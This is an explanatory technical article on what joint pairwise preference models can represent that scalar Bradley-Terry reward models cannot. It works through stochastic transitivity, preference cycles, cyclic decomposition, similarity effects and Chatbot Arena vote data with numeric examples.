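# What joint pairwise preference models can represent that scalar reward models cannot

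## What do a scalar reward model and a joint pairwise model each compute?

A reward model is a neural network that predicts which answers people will prefer. Developers of language models use it in place of human judgment because people cannot grade every answer a model produces during training. A pretrained language model has learned to continue text, rather than to follow a user's instructions. To train it to follow instructions, developers collect a limited number of human judgments, fit a reward model to them, and then adjust the language model to produce answers that the reward model predicts people will prefer. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) used it to turn OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT, and a recent textbook, *Deep Reinforcement Learning*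 (2026), still presents the same stages.

The judgments usually come as preference data, in which each record holds a prompt, two answers to it, and a person's choice between them. Developers ask for choices because raters often struggle to give accurate absolute ratings and find it easier to pick the better of two answers, as *RLHF Workflow* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) notes. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* lists a drawback of this format, which is that a choice may hide how strongly the person felt. Someone who finds answer A slightly better and someone who finds answer B unusable produce the same label. Labels from many people can be used to estimate a probability, which *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) describes as the probability that a randomly chosen human prefers one answer to the other, given the prompt. Both kinds of model try to estimate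 it.

The InstructGPT data shows roughly how noisy the labels are. About 40 contractors ranked four to nine answers per prompt, over some 33,000 training prompts. A ranking of K answers contains K(K−1)/2 comparisons, so each prompt yielded between 6 and 36. Ouyang and colleagues report that the contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time. If every pair were equally contested, 73% agreement would correspond to a split of roughly 84 to 16, since two independent people who each choose A with probability p agree with probability p² + (1−p)². A mixture of obvious cases and near coin-tosses could produce the same rate, so we can't tell from the rate alone how contested individual pairs were.

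### One answer in, one score out

A scalar reward model takes a prompt and one answer and outputs a single number, the score. It processes the two texts as one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a vector at each token. Each vector can incorporate information from earlier tokens, so the last one can carry information about the whole answer. A final layer converts that last vector into the score. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) describes this as the standard method today and adds that the outputs at all the other tokens are wasted.

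A score on its own predicts no preference. The Bradley-Terry model, a rule for paired comparisons that dates from 1952, supplies the link. For a prompt x and answers A and B:

P(A over B | x) = σ( r(x, A) − r(x, B) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r is the score, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The difference between the two scores equals the log-odds of preferring A, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of preferring A to the probability of preferring B. If A scores 1.0 and B scores 0.2, the difference is 0.8, the odds are e^0.8, or about 2.2 to 1, and the model predicts that 69% of people would choose A. Scores of 101.0 and 100.2 would give the same 69%, because only the difference enters the formula. The zero point is therefore arbitrary, and Ouyang and colleagues set it by shifting all scores so that answers written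 by their own labelers averaged zero.

Training adjusts the network to make the observed choices probable. The loss for one record is

−log σ( r(x, winner) − r(x, loser) )

With the scores above, the loss is 0.37 for a label favouring A and 1.17 for a label favouring B. Each training step pushes the winner's score up and the loser's down, in proportion to the probability the model gave the loser, which is 0.31 if the person chose A and 0.69 if the person chose B. If 100 people judge this pair and 69 choose A, the upward pushes on A's score total 69 × 0.31 and the downward pushes total 31 × 0.69. These totals are equal, so the gap stays at 0.8. A model can therefore learn a graded probability from labels that record only a winner, at least where the data has enough labels on that pair or similar pairs.

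### Two answers in, one preference out

A joint pairwise model reads the prompt and both answers in one input and outputs the probability that a person prefers the first. An early one for language-model answers is PairRanker, which Jiang, Ren and Lin (2023), in *LLM-Blender*, built to pick the best of several models' outputs. It strings the prompt and two candidates together with separator tokens and passes the sequence through a network in which tokens of one candidate can attend to (draw information from) tokens of the other. It then computes a score for each candidate and takes the difference as its confidence that the first is better. These scores belong to the pair. The same answer can get a different one when it meets a different rival. (PairRanker's own training labels came from automatic measures of similarity to a reference answer, but nothing in the design depends on that.)

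Dong and colleagues built their joint pairwise model from an ordinary language model. They wrote each record as a text containing the prompt, a "response A" and a "response B", and trained the model to continue it with the letter of the preferred response. To calculate the probability that A is preferred, they divided the probability of the letter A by the combined probability of A and B. If the model assigns 0.60 to A, 0.20 to B and the rest to other tokens, the probability that A is preferred is 75%. They also trained a scalar reward model from the same base model on the same collection of preference data, since a joint model needs no new kind of label.

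*Beyond Scalar Reward Model* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the losses for both models. Each loss is the negative logarithm of σ applied to some quantity, and that quantity is the only formal difference between the models. For the scalar model, it is r(x, A) − r(x, B), a difference between two terms that each involve one answer. For the joint model, it is r(x, A, B), a single function of the prompt and both answers that need not split into a part for A and a part for B.

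Many newer joint models generate reasoning before they give a verdict. The judge that Ye and colleagues trained writes a rationale and then names the better answer. The *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) takes exactly two answers and reasons about them before giving a judgment. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes the usual way to train such a judge by reinforcement learning, which is to give it a reward of 1 when its verdict matches the preference label and 0 otherwise. Because these models output a choice, getting a probability requires either sampling several verdicts and counting them or reading the probability the model assigns to each possible verdict.

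### When the rival enters the computation

Zang (2025), in *Alleviating Attention Hacking in Discriminative Reward Modeling through Interaction Distillation*, illustrates the architectural difference with a customer who asks why an order has been stuck on "shipped". One answer apologises, confirms a delay and says that the company has contacted the carrier for expedited processing. The other says that logistics are beyond the company's control and that the customer should just wait. A joint model can relate "expedited" in one answer to "wait" in the other while processing the text. A scalar model reduces each answer to one number without using the other answer.

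A scalar reward model scores each answer without seeing the other, both in training and afterwards. The training loss compares the two scores, so each update depends on both texts, and the network can learn which features tend to win against the rivals that were common in its data. Munos and colleagues describe this as an implicit comparison between the answer and the distribution of answers in the training set, and they show that the best-fitting scores change when that distribution changes. The factored preference model is an intermediate design that also reads each answer alone but may represent it as a vector instead of a single number. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) propose one in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*.

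Scalar and joint models both use the prompt as context, so a scalar model can give a two-line answer a high score when the user asked for brevity and a low one when the user asked for detail. Only the joint model also uses the competing answer as context.

Reading two answers together does bring in a problem that separate scores never have. The probability that a person prefers A to B and the probability that the person prefers B to A must sum to one, whichever answer comes first in the input:

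P(A over B | x) = 1 − P(B over A | x)

Swapping the two answers must flip the sign of the log-odds that one is preferred to the other, and change nothing else. A scalar model always meets this condition because r(x, A) − r(x, B) is the negative of r(x, B) − r(x, A). Zhang and colleagues point out that joint models can break it even after training on shuffled orders. People who use joint models therefore commonly run both orders and average the results. For example, if a model gives A a 75% chance of being preferred in one order and 61% in the other, the average is 68%.

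### The cost of comparing K answers

A scalar model needs K forward passes to compare K answers to one prompt, and the differences between the scores then determine every pairwise probability. A joint model needs one pass for each pair, which is K(K−1)/2 passes, or K(K−1) to cover both orders. For nine answers, the scalar model needs 9 passes and the joint model needs 36 or 72. For sixteen answers, the scalar model needs 16 and the joint model needs 120 or 240. Each joint pass also has a longer input because it contains two answers, and generating a written verdict takes additional compute. Ouyang and colleagues used the scalar model's efficiency in training, where one pass per answer was enough for all the comparisons from a prompt.

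Pairwise comparison takes more computation during reinforcement learning, when the language model produces a group of K answers to each prompt and every answer needs a reward. *PaTaRM* (Jian, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) adds that a judge that only compares cannot assess an answer by itself, and that turning its comparisons into one reward per answer introduces approximation errors. The training run in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) compares all pairs of answers to each prompt, but other methods use fewer comparisons. *IRPM* (2026) mentions a knockout tournament, which needs on the order of K log K comparisons, and comparison with a single sampled reference answer, which needs on the order of K. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) picks one answer at random as a pivot and compares it with each of the others in both orders, which takes 2(K−1) readings, or 30 for sixteen answers.

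These shortcuts don't compute most of the preference table (the probabilities for every pair in the set). If a single score per answer determines the preferences, that hardly matters, because accurate comparisons with one pivot determine every other entry. If no such score exists, a different pivot may give a different ranking. *You Only Judge Once* (2026) instead places all the answers in one sequence and scores each of them in a single pass. Each answer gets a scalar score, but that score can depend on the answers before it in the sequence.

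### Expressing, learning and what there is to learn

Arguments about the two models often run together three questions that have separate answers.

A model's expressiveness is the set of preference tables that some setting of its parameters can produce. A joint model computes a preference for each pair separately, so in principle it can produce any table, including a preference cycle, in which people usually prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Expressiveness is a mathematical property, so experiments on human data don't bear on it.

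A joint model may be able to represent a preference cycle but never learn one from its data. Munos and colleagues show that with unlimited data and a perfect fit, a joint model recovers the true probability for every pair the data covers, however the answers were sampled. They add that with finite data or an imperfect model, the estimate for a pair depends on how much data lies near it.

Whether a joint model uses its extra capacity also depends on the data. If human choices all followed from one underlying score, a perfectly trained joint model would reproduce the Bradley-Terry table. The collection method matters too. An InstructGPT contractor who ranked nine answers could not report a cycle among them, even if their preferences contained one, because a ranking puts the answers in a single order. A cycle could appear only when several people's rankings of the same answers were combined.

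Accuracy alone does not separate these questions. Ye and colleagues trained a scalar model and a joint version of it on the same labels and found no significant difference in how often each picked the preferred answer. Their data may have contained no preferences that a single score couldn't represent, or the joint model may have failed to learn them. The models may also have differed in their probabilities, which accuracy ignores, since predictions of 51% and 99% count the same when they favor the same answer. Even if a joint model were more accurate, the preferences might still follow from a single score, with quality differences that are easier to detect when the two texts are side by side.

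## Which patterns of preference can a single score express?

For three answers A, B and C to one prompt, a preference table consists of the three probabilities P(A over B), P(B over C) and P(A over C). A joint pairwise model can output any three numbers between 0 and 1, but how many of those tables a single score can express depends on what we require of it. The strictest requirement is that the scores reproduce every probability through the Bradley-Terry formula. A looser one allows any formula that favours higher scores, and a much looser one requires only that the majority's choice get the higher score in every pair. Each looser requirement admits every table that meets the stricter one and some more, so the three classes are nested, and all of them sit inside the set of all possible tables.

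### Bradley-Terry: log-odds that add up

Suppose 73% of people prefer A to B and 73% prefer B to C. The log-odds of 73% are almost exactly 1, so the Bradley-Terry model has to score A one point above B and B one point above C. That puts A two points above C, so the model has to predict that 88% of people prefer A to C (σ(2) ≈ 0.88), whatever the actual percentage is.

The general condition concerns loops. Write ℓ(A, B) for the log-odds of preferring A to B. If scores exist, then going from A to B to C and back to A gives

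ℓ(A, B) + ℓ(B, C) + ℓ(C, A) = (r(A) − r(B)) + (r(B) − r(C)) + (r(C) − r(A)) = 0

The log-odds around a longer loop also sum to zero, because each score enters once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, proves the converse, that Bradley-Terry scores exist if the log-odds sum to zero around every loop of compared pairs. One can find these scores by giving one answer the score 0 and following the compared pairs outward, using the log-odds to work out each new score. Two routes to the same answer always give the same score, because going out by one and back by the other makes a loop, whose log-odds sum to zero. If the comparisons connect all the answers, the scores are unique up to a constant added to every score.

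An older version of the condition works with probabilities. He and Natenzon (2023), in *Moderate Utility*, trace it to Luce's work of 1959:

P(A over B) · P(B over C) · P(C over A) = P(A over C) · P(C over B) · P(B over A)

Suppose three people each judge a different pair. The left side is the chance that their votes form the cycle A over B, B over C, C over A, and the right side is the chance of the opposite cycle. For the table 0.73, 0.73, 0.88, each chance is about 6.4%, so about 13% of such trios of votes form a cycle even though a single score generated all the probabilities. A few circular votes are therefore no evidence against a single score. That evidence has to come from the probabilities, which take many votes per pair to estimate.

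### Any increasing comparison rule

If P(A over C) drops to 0.76 and the other two probabilities stay at 0.73, the log-odds sum to about 0.84 around the loop, so no Bradley-Terry scores exist. A score could still determine these preferences through a different formula. For example, A, B and C could have scores of 2, 1 and 0, with a rule that turns a one-point gap into 0.73 and a two-point gap into 0.76. Under this rule, the second point of a lead raises the probability much less than the first.

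Psychologists call the general property simple scalability. A table has it if there is a score r and a function F such that

P(A over B) = F( r(A), r(B) )

where F strictly increases in its first argument and strictly decreases in its second. F does not have to work on the difference between the scores. Two answers with equal scores must split people evenly, because swapping them changes nothing, so a majority for A over B means that A has the higher score.

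Every table of pairwise preference probabilities that a single score can express satisfies strong stochastic transitivity. In such a table, the probability that one response is preferred to another rises with the first response's score and falls with the second's. Suppose majorities prefer A to B and B to C, so that r(A) > r(B) > r(C). Then P(A over C) is greater than P(B over C) because A scores higher than B, and greater than P(A over B) because C scores lower than B. A therefore beats C by a larger margin than A beats B or B beats C.

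Tversky and Russo proved in 1969 that the converse also holds, but their condition is slightly stronger than the one most authors call "strong stochastic transitivity", according to Ryan (2016), *Representation of Binary Choice Probabilities. Part I*. The usual version says that if P(A over B) and P(B over C) are both at least 1/2, then P(A over C) is at least as large as the larger of them. Tversky and Russo's version adds that if both are strictly above 1/2, then P(A over C) must be strictly larger than both. In Ryan's example, all three probabilities are 2/3, which satisfies the usual condition but not the stricter one. No strictly increasing rule can produce these probabilities, because A scores higher than B and would therefore have to beat C more often than B does. A rule with flat stretches can produce them. Ryan shows that for a finite set of answers, the usual condition corresponds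 exactly to rules that allow flat stretches, provided the scores still order every majority correctly. The distinction matters little in practice when the probabilities are estimated, because no amount of data can establish that two of them are exactly equal.

The converse holds because, under Tversky and Russo's condition, an answer that beats another also does better than it against any third answer. One can then rank the answers by majority preference, number them from the bottom (with equal numbers for ties), and read the values of F from the table.

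A single score cannot express a table in which A beats B with probability 0.80, B beats C with probability 0.65, and A beats C with probability 0.70. The majorities require A to have the highest score and C the lowest. Since C scores lower than B, A should beat C more often than it beats B, but in the table it beats C less often. This argument assumes only that F is increasing, so replacing σ in a scalar reward model with another increasing curve would not help.

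### When scores can only order the answers

Moderate stochastic transitivity requires less. If majorities prefer A to B and B to C, then P(A over C) must exceed the smaller of the two probabilities, or all three must be equal. The table 0.80, 0.65, 0.70 passes because 0.70 is above 0.65. He and Natenzon prove that the tables with this property are exactly those in which the gap in score, divided by a distance between the two options, determines the probability. That distance is a property of the pair, so scoring each option separately can't supply it. One experiment they cite found a similar pattern to the table's in female túngara frogs, which chose mating call B over A in 63% of trials, A over C in 84%, and B over C in only 69%.

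When the probabilities are 0.73, 0.73 and 0.60, moderate transitivity fails too, since 0.60 is below 0.73. Weak stochastic transitivity still holds, because it requires only that P(A over C) be at least 1/2. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 for A, B and C rank the majority's choice higher in all three pairs. But these scores don't measure the size of each majority, and no increasing rule applied to them could reproduce the three probabilities.

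He and Natenzon compare how restrictive these conditions are by counting the ways each allows the probabilities to be ordered by size. Suppose the majorities follow the order A, B, C and no two of the three probabilities are equal. Weak transitivity allows all six orders. Moderate transitivity rules out the two in which P(A over C) is the smallest. Strong transitivity allows only the two in which P(A over C) is the largest. The differences grow quickly with the number of answers. With five answers, moderate transitivity allows fewer than one in 17 of the orders that weak transitivity allows. A score can therefore rank every pair correctly but poorly describe how strongly people prefer one answer to another.

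Finally, suppose 73% prefer A to B, 73% prefer B to C, and 40% prefer A to C. The other 60% prefer C to A, so the majority preferences form a cycle. Matching all the majorities would require r(A) > r(B), r(B) > r(C) and r(C) > r(A), which no three numbers satisfy.

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) show in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that, for three or more answers with no exact ties, some reward model captures the preferences if and only if there is no preference cycle (Theorem 2.1). Here, a reward model captures the preferences if, whenever more than half of people prefer one answer to another, the preferred answer has the higher score. The example above shows why this is impossible with a cycle. Without a cycle, some answer must beat all the rest. Otherwise one could keep moving from each answer to one that beats it until an answer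 came up twice, which would be a cycle. The reward model can give the unbeaten answer the top score, then rank the remaining answers the same way.

Liu and colleagues also show that checking for cycles of three is enough to detect any cycle. Suppose a cycle of four or more answers begins with A over B and B over C. If C beats A, those three answers form a cycle. If A beats C, removing B leaves a cycle with one fewer answer. Repeating this step eventually gives a cycle of three. The argument depends on the no-ties assumption, because a cycle of four whose opposite members tie contains no cycle of three.

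Liu and colleagues deliberately used the weakest definition of "captures" in their theorem, so that a failure under it would rule out every kind of reward model. Success under it therefore means little. For example, the table with 0.60 has no cycle, and some reward model captures it in their sense, but neither the Bradley-Terry model nor any other increasing rule can reproduce its probabilities.

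### Splitting a table into scores and a remainder

*Statistical Ranking and Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (Jiang, Lim and colleagues, 2008) gives a way to measure how badly a table breaks the Bradley-Terry condition. It treats pairwise comparisons as flows along the edges of a graph, and splits the flows into a part that comes from scores and a part that circulates. Applied to log-odds, the method finds the scores whose differences best fit the observed log-odds by least squares. The remainder is the cyclic component. If every pair counts equally, the best score for an answer is its average log-odds against all the answers in the set, with 0 for the comparison with itself.

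For the table 0.73, 0.73, 0.40, the log-odds are roughly 1.0 for A over B, 1.0 for B over C and −0.4 for A over C. The averages are

- A: (0 + 1.0 − 0.4) / 3 = 0.2
- B: (−1.0 + 0 + 1.0) / 3 = 0
- C: (0.4 − 1.0 + 0) / 3 = −0.2

These scores account for log-odds of 0.2 for A over B, 0.2 for B over C and 0.4 for A over C. Subtracting them from the observed values leaves 0.8 for A over B, 0.8 for B over C and 0.8 for C over A. In this remainder, each answer's advantage over one rival equals its disadvantage against the other, so no change to the scores could account for any of it. The score part and the cyclic remainder are orthogonal, so their sums of squares add up to the observed total of 2.16. The score part contributes 0.24 and the cyclic part 1.92, or 89%.

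A table can have a cyclic component without containing a preference cycle. In the table with 0.76, the cyclic component makes up 7% of the total square, although an increasing rule applied to score gaps reproduces the table perfectly. In the table with 0.60, it makes up 39%, although scores can match every majority. The size of the component also depends on the scale. If the 0.76 table were converted to score gaps using the rule that maps gaps of one and two points to 0.73 and 0.76, it would have no cyclic component. Koriyama and Liang (2026), in *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, show that a change of scale can also introduce a remainder. They measure how far a general pairwise utility, which represents how strongly people prefer one output to another, is from a sum of one term per output. If the utility is the log-odds and the Bradley-Terry model holds, the distance is zero.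 If the utility is the probability minus one half, the same preferences generally leave a small remainder because σ is nonlinear.

In larger sets, the remainder can have more structure. Jiang and colleagues separate circulation around triangles from circulation that appears only in longer loops. They imagine a group of gourmets who cannot agree on how to rank hamburgers, hot dogs and pizza, or caviar, foie gras and truffles, but who nearly all prefer anything in the second group to anything in the first. The circulation would then be mostly local, and a ranking would be reliable between the groups but not within them. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa, 2026) notes that if the data covers every pair, the long-loop part vanishes and triangles account for all of the remainder.

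Xing calculates how much leaving out the remainder worsens predictions. When the log-odds are small, even the best Bradley-Terry scores add an average log loss per comparison of about one eighth of the mean squared cyclic component. For the table with 0.76, that formula gives 0.010, and solving for the best scores directly gives 0.008. A model that predicted the true probabilities would still have an average loss of 0.57 on this table, because people disagree, so someone comparing test losses could easily miss an extra 0.008.

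### What a Bradley-Terry fit does with a table outside its class

When no scores fit the preferences exactly, training still reaches a point where the labels' upward and downward pushes on each score balance. If every pair has the same number of labels, this happens when each answer's predicted win rates add up to the same total as its actual win rates. The table below applies this condition to the five examples, assuming unlimited labels spread evenly over the three pairs. It lists probabilities in the order A over B, B over C, A over C.

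| True probabilities | Strictest condition they meet | Cyclic share of squared log-odds | Bradley-Terry fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.73, 0.73, 0.88 | Bradley-Terry | 0% | 0.73, 0.73, 0.88 |
| 0.73, 0.73, 0.76 | simple scalability | 7% | 0.68, 0.68, 0.81 |
| 0.80, 0.65, 0.70 | moderate transitivity | 15% | 0.72, 0.57, 0.78 |
| 0.73, 0.73, 0.60 | weak transitivity | 39% | 0.61, 0.61, 0.72 |
| 0.73, 0.73, 0.40 | none | 89% | 0.54, 0.54, 0.59 |

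In the table with 0.60, A's win rates total 1.33 both in the data (0.73 + 0.60) and in the fit (0.61 + 0.72). The fit gets all three majorities right, but it makes A against C the most lopsided contest when it is the closest in the data. Anyone who used these scores to judge how sure people are would wrongly conclude that they are surest about A and C.

The fitted scores are close to the score part of the log-odds but not equal to it. In the table with 0.40, the least-squares gap between A and B is 0.20 and the Bradley-Terry gap is 0.17. Okahara and colleagues explain that fitting win-loss data minimises a divergence between probabilities, after σ has transformed the log-odds nonlinearly, so even a perfectly balanced design does not recover the score part exactly. Xing shows that the fitted scores and the score part agree closely when the log-odds are small.

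Matching the totals also fixes the ranking. If we add one half to each answer's total, as if it had also been compared with itself, the fitted total for an answer with score s is the sum of σ(s − r(X)) over all answers X in the set. This sum rises with s, so a higher fitted score always goes with a higher average win rate. Ranking by average win rate is the Borda count, a voting rule in which each voter gives an option one point for every option placed below it. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2023) proves that standard preference learning, including RLHF, implicitly applies this rule to hidden context, meaning anything that influenced a label and is missing from the training data, such as who gave it. The paper contrasts this rule with aggregating by expected utility. For example, if 60 people out of 100 find A slightly better than B and the other 40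 find A useless, the labels favour A by 60 to 40 and the fitted score also favours A, but an average of how much each person values each answer could easily favour B.

A ranking by average win rate can also contradict a majority preference. Xing constructs a case with three answers whose true values are 2 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C. The log-odds are ε for A over B, ε for A over C, and 5ε for B over C, where ε is a small positive number. Raters in this case easily notice why B is better than C but tend to overlook why A is better than C. The majority favours the better answer in every pair, so A is a Condorcet winner, an answer that a majority prefers to each of the others. The Bradley-Terry fit nevertheless ranks B above A, with scores of about 3.33ε for B, 2.67ε for A and zero for C.

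Xing reports that the reversal still occurs at ε = 0.4, where the probabilities are no longer close to one half. At this value, 60% prefer A to B, 60% prefer A to C and 88% prefer B to C. A's average win rate is 60%, while B's is 64% because its large win over C outweighs its loss to A. The fitted scores predict that 47% prefer A to B. Since the majorities form no cycle, some scores would have matched all three. Minimizing the Bradley-Terry loss gives different scores because it trades an error on one pair against errors on the others.

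That trade-off depends on how many labels each pair has. In the least-squares approximation, the fit ranks A first again once the data contains more than twice as many comparisons of A with B as of each of the other pairs. Munos and colleagues found that the best-fitting scores change with the distribution of answers. The ranking can change too, so a different sampling plan can put a different answer first even when people's preferences stay the same.

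When majority preferences among three answers form a cycle, a scalar model can get at most two of the three pairs right, whatever the sampling plan or loss function, because any ranking of the answers disagrees with at least one majority. Liu and colleagues give the classic balanced case, in which one third of people rank the answers A, B, C, one third rank them B, C, A, and one third rank them C, A, B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Every answer has an average win rate of one half, so a Bradley-Terry fit gives them all the same score and predicts 50% for every pair. A score fitted only to pick winners could get two pairs right and would agree with 56% of individual labels, while a joint pairwise model could agree with 67%. This gap of 11 percentage points applies to triples like this one, so its effect on a whole dataset depends on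 how common they are.

### Pairs that form no loop

The Bradley-Terry condition restricts only sums around loops, so scores can fit any data without loops. If a prompt has one labelled pair and 90% of people prefer A to B, scores of about 2.2 and 0 reproduce that preference. If it has two pairs, A with B and B with C, we can match any two probabilities by fixing A's score, choosing B's to match the first, and then choosing C's to match the second. People's preference between A and C might contradict those scores, but the data doesn't include that comparison.

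If two answers are already connected through other comparisons, comparing them directly closes a loop and adds one condition. A set of n answers has n(n−1)/2 pairs but only n−1 free differences in score, so a complete table of preferences must meet (n−1)(n−2)/2 conditions for a single score to express it. That is 1 condition for 3 answers, 3 for 4 answers, and 28 for 9 answers.

The way people collect comparisons determines how many of these conditions they can test. Comparing every answer only with a single pivot, one of the shortcuts that save computation in training, produces pairs that form no loops. With 16 answers, there are 15 such comparisons, and some set of scores fits their probabilities perfectly, even if the other 105 pairs contain many cycles. Scores can also match any single contractor's ranking, since a ranking cannot contain a cycle.

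Many preference datasets pair each prompt with just two answers. A scalar reward model and a joint pairwise model may well differ in accuracy on such a test set. But some score function matches every test pair, so the difference cannot show that a single score can't express the preferences. The joint model may just be better at detecting differences in quality.

Preference cycles could cause a scalar model to make mistakes even when no single prompt contains a full cycle. Suppose people tend to prefer concise answers to thorough ones, thorough ones to friendly ones, and friendly ones to concise ones, and each prompt shows only one of these match-ups. A score function could fit all the labels if its scores depended on which match-up each prompt had. But a scoring network trained on other prompts can't determine the match-up from the prompt alone, so it would make mistakes that a joint model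 avoids. Accuracy on single pairs would not distinguish these mistakes from those caused by difficulty in reading the answers.

Telling the explanations apart requires labels on all three pairs of a triple, with enough on each pair to estimate a probability. In the example above, separating an arbitrary increasing rule from the Bradley-Terry model means distinguishing 0.76 from 0.88 for A over C. This takes roughly 50 labels on that pair, even if the other two probabilities are known exactly.

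## How can the strength of a preference depend on the competing answer?

No single score can represent the table 0.80, 0.65, 0.70, even though it contains no preference cycle. Such a table can arise when the competing answer changes how sharply people tell the two answers apart, but not which one they think is better. Economists and psychologists have studied this since the 1950s, mostly with consumer goods, gambles and shapes. Researchers have recently looked for the same pattern in votes on chatbots.

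### Near-copies

In 1960 the economist Gérard Debreu objected to Luce's theory of choice with an example about three recordings: a Debussy quartet, Beethoven's eighth symphony, and the same symphony under another conductor. Suppose listeners split evenly between the quartet and the symphony, since that choice is a matter of taste. The two Beethoven recordings differ only in the conducting, so most listeners pick the one that is conducted slightly better. To explain this majority with one score per recording, we would need a wide gap between the scores of the two Beethoven recordings. The better one would then also have to beat the quartet by a wide margin, but there is no reason to expect a small improvement in the conducting to settle the choice between Beethoven and Debussy.

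He and Natenzon retell a version that others credit to the statistician L. J. Savage. A child can't choose between a bicycle and a pony. The shopkeeper brings out a second bicycle, identical except for small improvements such as a bell, and the child still can't choose between it and the pony. But when the choice is between the two bicycles, the child immediately takes the one with the bell.

Tversky and Russo found the same pattern when they asked prison inmates in Michigan which of two rectangles had the larger area. Two of the rectangles had equal areas but different shapes, and the inmates chose each half the time when comparing them. They chose a third, slightly larger rectangle 85% of the time over the one it resembled but only 67% of the time over the other, although the difference in area was the same. The question had a right answer, so the effect does not require people to disagree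 about what is good.

The strength of a preference can also depend on the competing option when there is no right answer. Soltani, De Martino and Camerer adjusted a risky gamble and a safer one for each of 21 students until the student chose them about equally often. When a third gamble was plainly better than the safer one, students chose it over the safer one 95% of the time but over the risky one 78% of the time. When the third gamble was plainly worse than the safer one, they chose it over the safer one 4% of the time and over the risky one 33% of the time.

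### A score gap divided by a distance

The moderate utility model, which the psychologist Henry Halff proposed in 1976, keeps one score per option and adds a distance between options:

P(A over B) = F( (r(A) − r(B)) / d(A, B) )

F is an increasing function with F(0) = 1/2, and d measures how different the two options are. The same gap in score produces a larger majority when the options are more similar. The majority still prefers the option with the higher score, so these preferences can never form a cycle.

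We can reproduce the table's three probabilities, 0.80, 0.65 and 0.70, using σ for F. The scores are 1.17 for A, 0.62 for B and 0 for C, and the distances are 0.40 between A and B, 1.00 between B and C, and 1.38 between A and C. On this reading, A and B are near-copies, and C is a different kind of answer.

The distances must satisfy the triangle inequality, so the distance from A to C is never longer than the route through B. The score gap between A and C is the sum of the A-to-B and B-to-C gaps, and the distance is at most the sum of the corresponding distances. The ratio of gap to distance for A and C therefore can't be lower than both of the other ratios, so A against C can't be closer to even than both of the other contests. He and Natenzon show that without the triangle inequality, the formula fits every table that satisfies weak stochastic transitivity, including 0.73, 0.73, 0.60.

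Elimination by aspects, an older theory in this family, treats each option as a set of valued features and defines the distance between two options as the total value of the features they don't share. Suppose the plain bicycle and the pony each have features worth 10 in total, with none in common, and the bell is worth 1. The bicycle with the bell beats the plain bicycle every time, because the bell is the only feature they don't share. Against the pony, the score gap is still 1 but the distance is 21, so the bicycle with the bell wins with probability 52%.

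A flexible distance could be chosen to fit many results that would otherwise contradict the model, and choices among a finite set of options don't determine the scores and distances uniquely. But the choices do reveal how some distances compare. If A beats B more often than it beats C, and B beats or ties with C, then A must be closer to B than to C. He and Natenzon compared these inferences with measured attributes of the gambles and of the frog calls that also break strong transitivity, and found that options inferred to be close also had similar attributes.

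A joint pairwise model can learn the scores and the distance together, while a scalar reward model has no place for d.

### Correlated noise

Another way to derive such a distance goes back to the psychologist L. L. Thurstone in 1927. On each occasion, a person's impression of an option equals its score plus random noise, and the person picks the option with the better impression. If the noise is normally distributed, with standard deviation s for every option and correlation ρ between A and B, then

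P(A over B) = Φ( (r(A) − r(B)) / (s √(2(1 − ρ))) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Noise that affects both options equally cancels when a person compares them, so a high correlation leaves little to obscure the difference in score. The noise can stand for one person's changing mood or for differences between people. If two answers share a chatty tone, for example, a reader who dislikes chattiness marks down both.

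Suppose A is a slightly improved revision of a draft B, and C is an unrelated answer as good as B. Let A have a score of 0.3 and B and C scores of 0, with s = 1. The noise in A and B has a correlation of 0.9, and neither is correlated with the noise in C. The noise in the comparison of A with B then has a standard deviation of 0.45, so A wins 75% of the time. When A is compared with C, the standard deviation is 1.41, and A wins 58% of the time. B and C each win half the time against each other.

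A Bradley-Terry model fit to equal numbers of labels on the three pairs would predict 69%, 64% and 44%. It would rank B below C, although people like them equally, because B's one-sided losses to its own revision lower its score.

*A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) fitted a model of this kind to human votes on chatbots, letting the noise correlate differently for each pair. A full set of variances and covariances has m(m+1)/2 entries for m chatbots, or 8,385 for 129 chatbots, so the paper used a version with fewer parameters. The model can represent sharper preferences between near-copies, but the paper did not test whether the pairs with sharper preferences were the similar ones.

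### Votes between related chatbots

In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) ran that test on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors read answers from two anonymous language models and vote for one or call a tie. The site's leaderboard gives each model a Bradley-Terry score. Many models are near-copies of one another, such as successive releases of the same product. If the theory applies, votes between near-copies should be more lopsided than their scores imply.

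The property they measured is decisiveness, or how steeply the odds of winning rise with the gap in score. They added a multiplier k to the Bradley-Terry rule:

log-odds of i over j = k × (score of i − score of j)

The multiplier k is set to 1 for unrelated models, and one value is estimated for each of three kinds of related pairs: versions of the same model, different sizes within one generation, and other models from the same lab. These labels were assigned from public names and documentation before any votes were used. The restriction is necessary because votes alone can't determine both the scores and a separate multiplier for every pair.

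The main dataset contained about 1.8 million votes on 129 models, cast between April 2023 and August 2024. After dropping ties and rarely compared pairs, Bakshi and colleagues estimated multipliers of 1.37 for versions (95% interval 1.20 to 1.76), 1.26 for sizes (1.14 to 1.34) and 1.12 for models from one lab (1.01 to 1.19). A multiplier of 1.37 raises a predicted 70% to 76% and a predicted 55% to 57%. On the Thurstone reading, the three multipliers correspond to noise correlations of about 0.47, 0.37 and 0.20, assuming that noise is uncorrelated between unrelated models.

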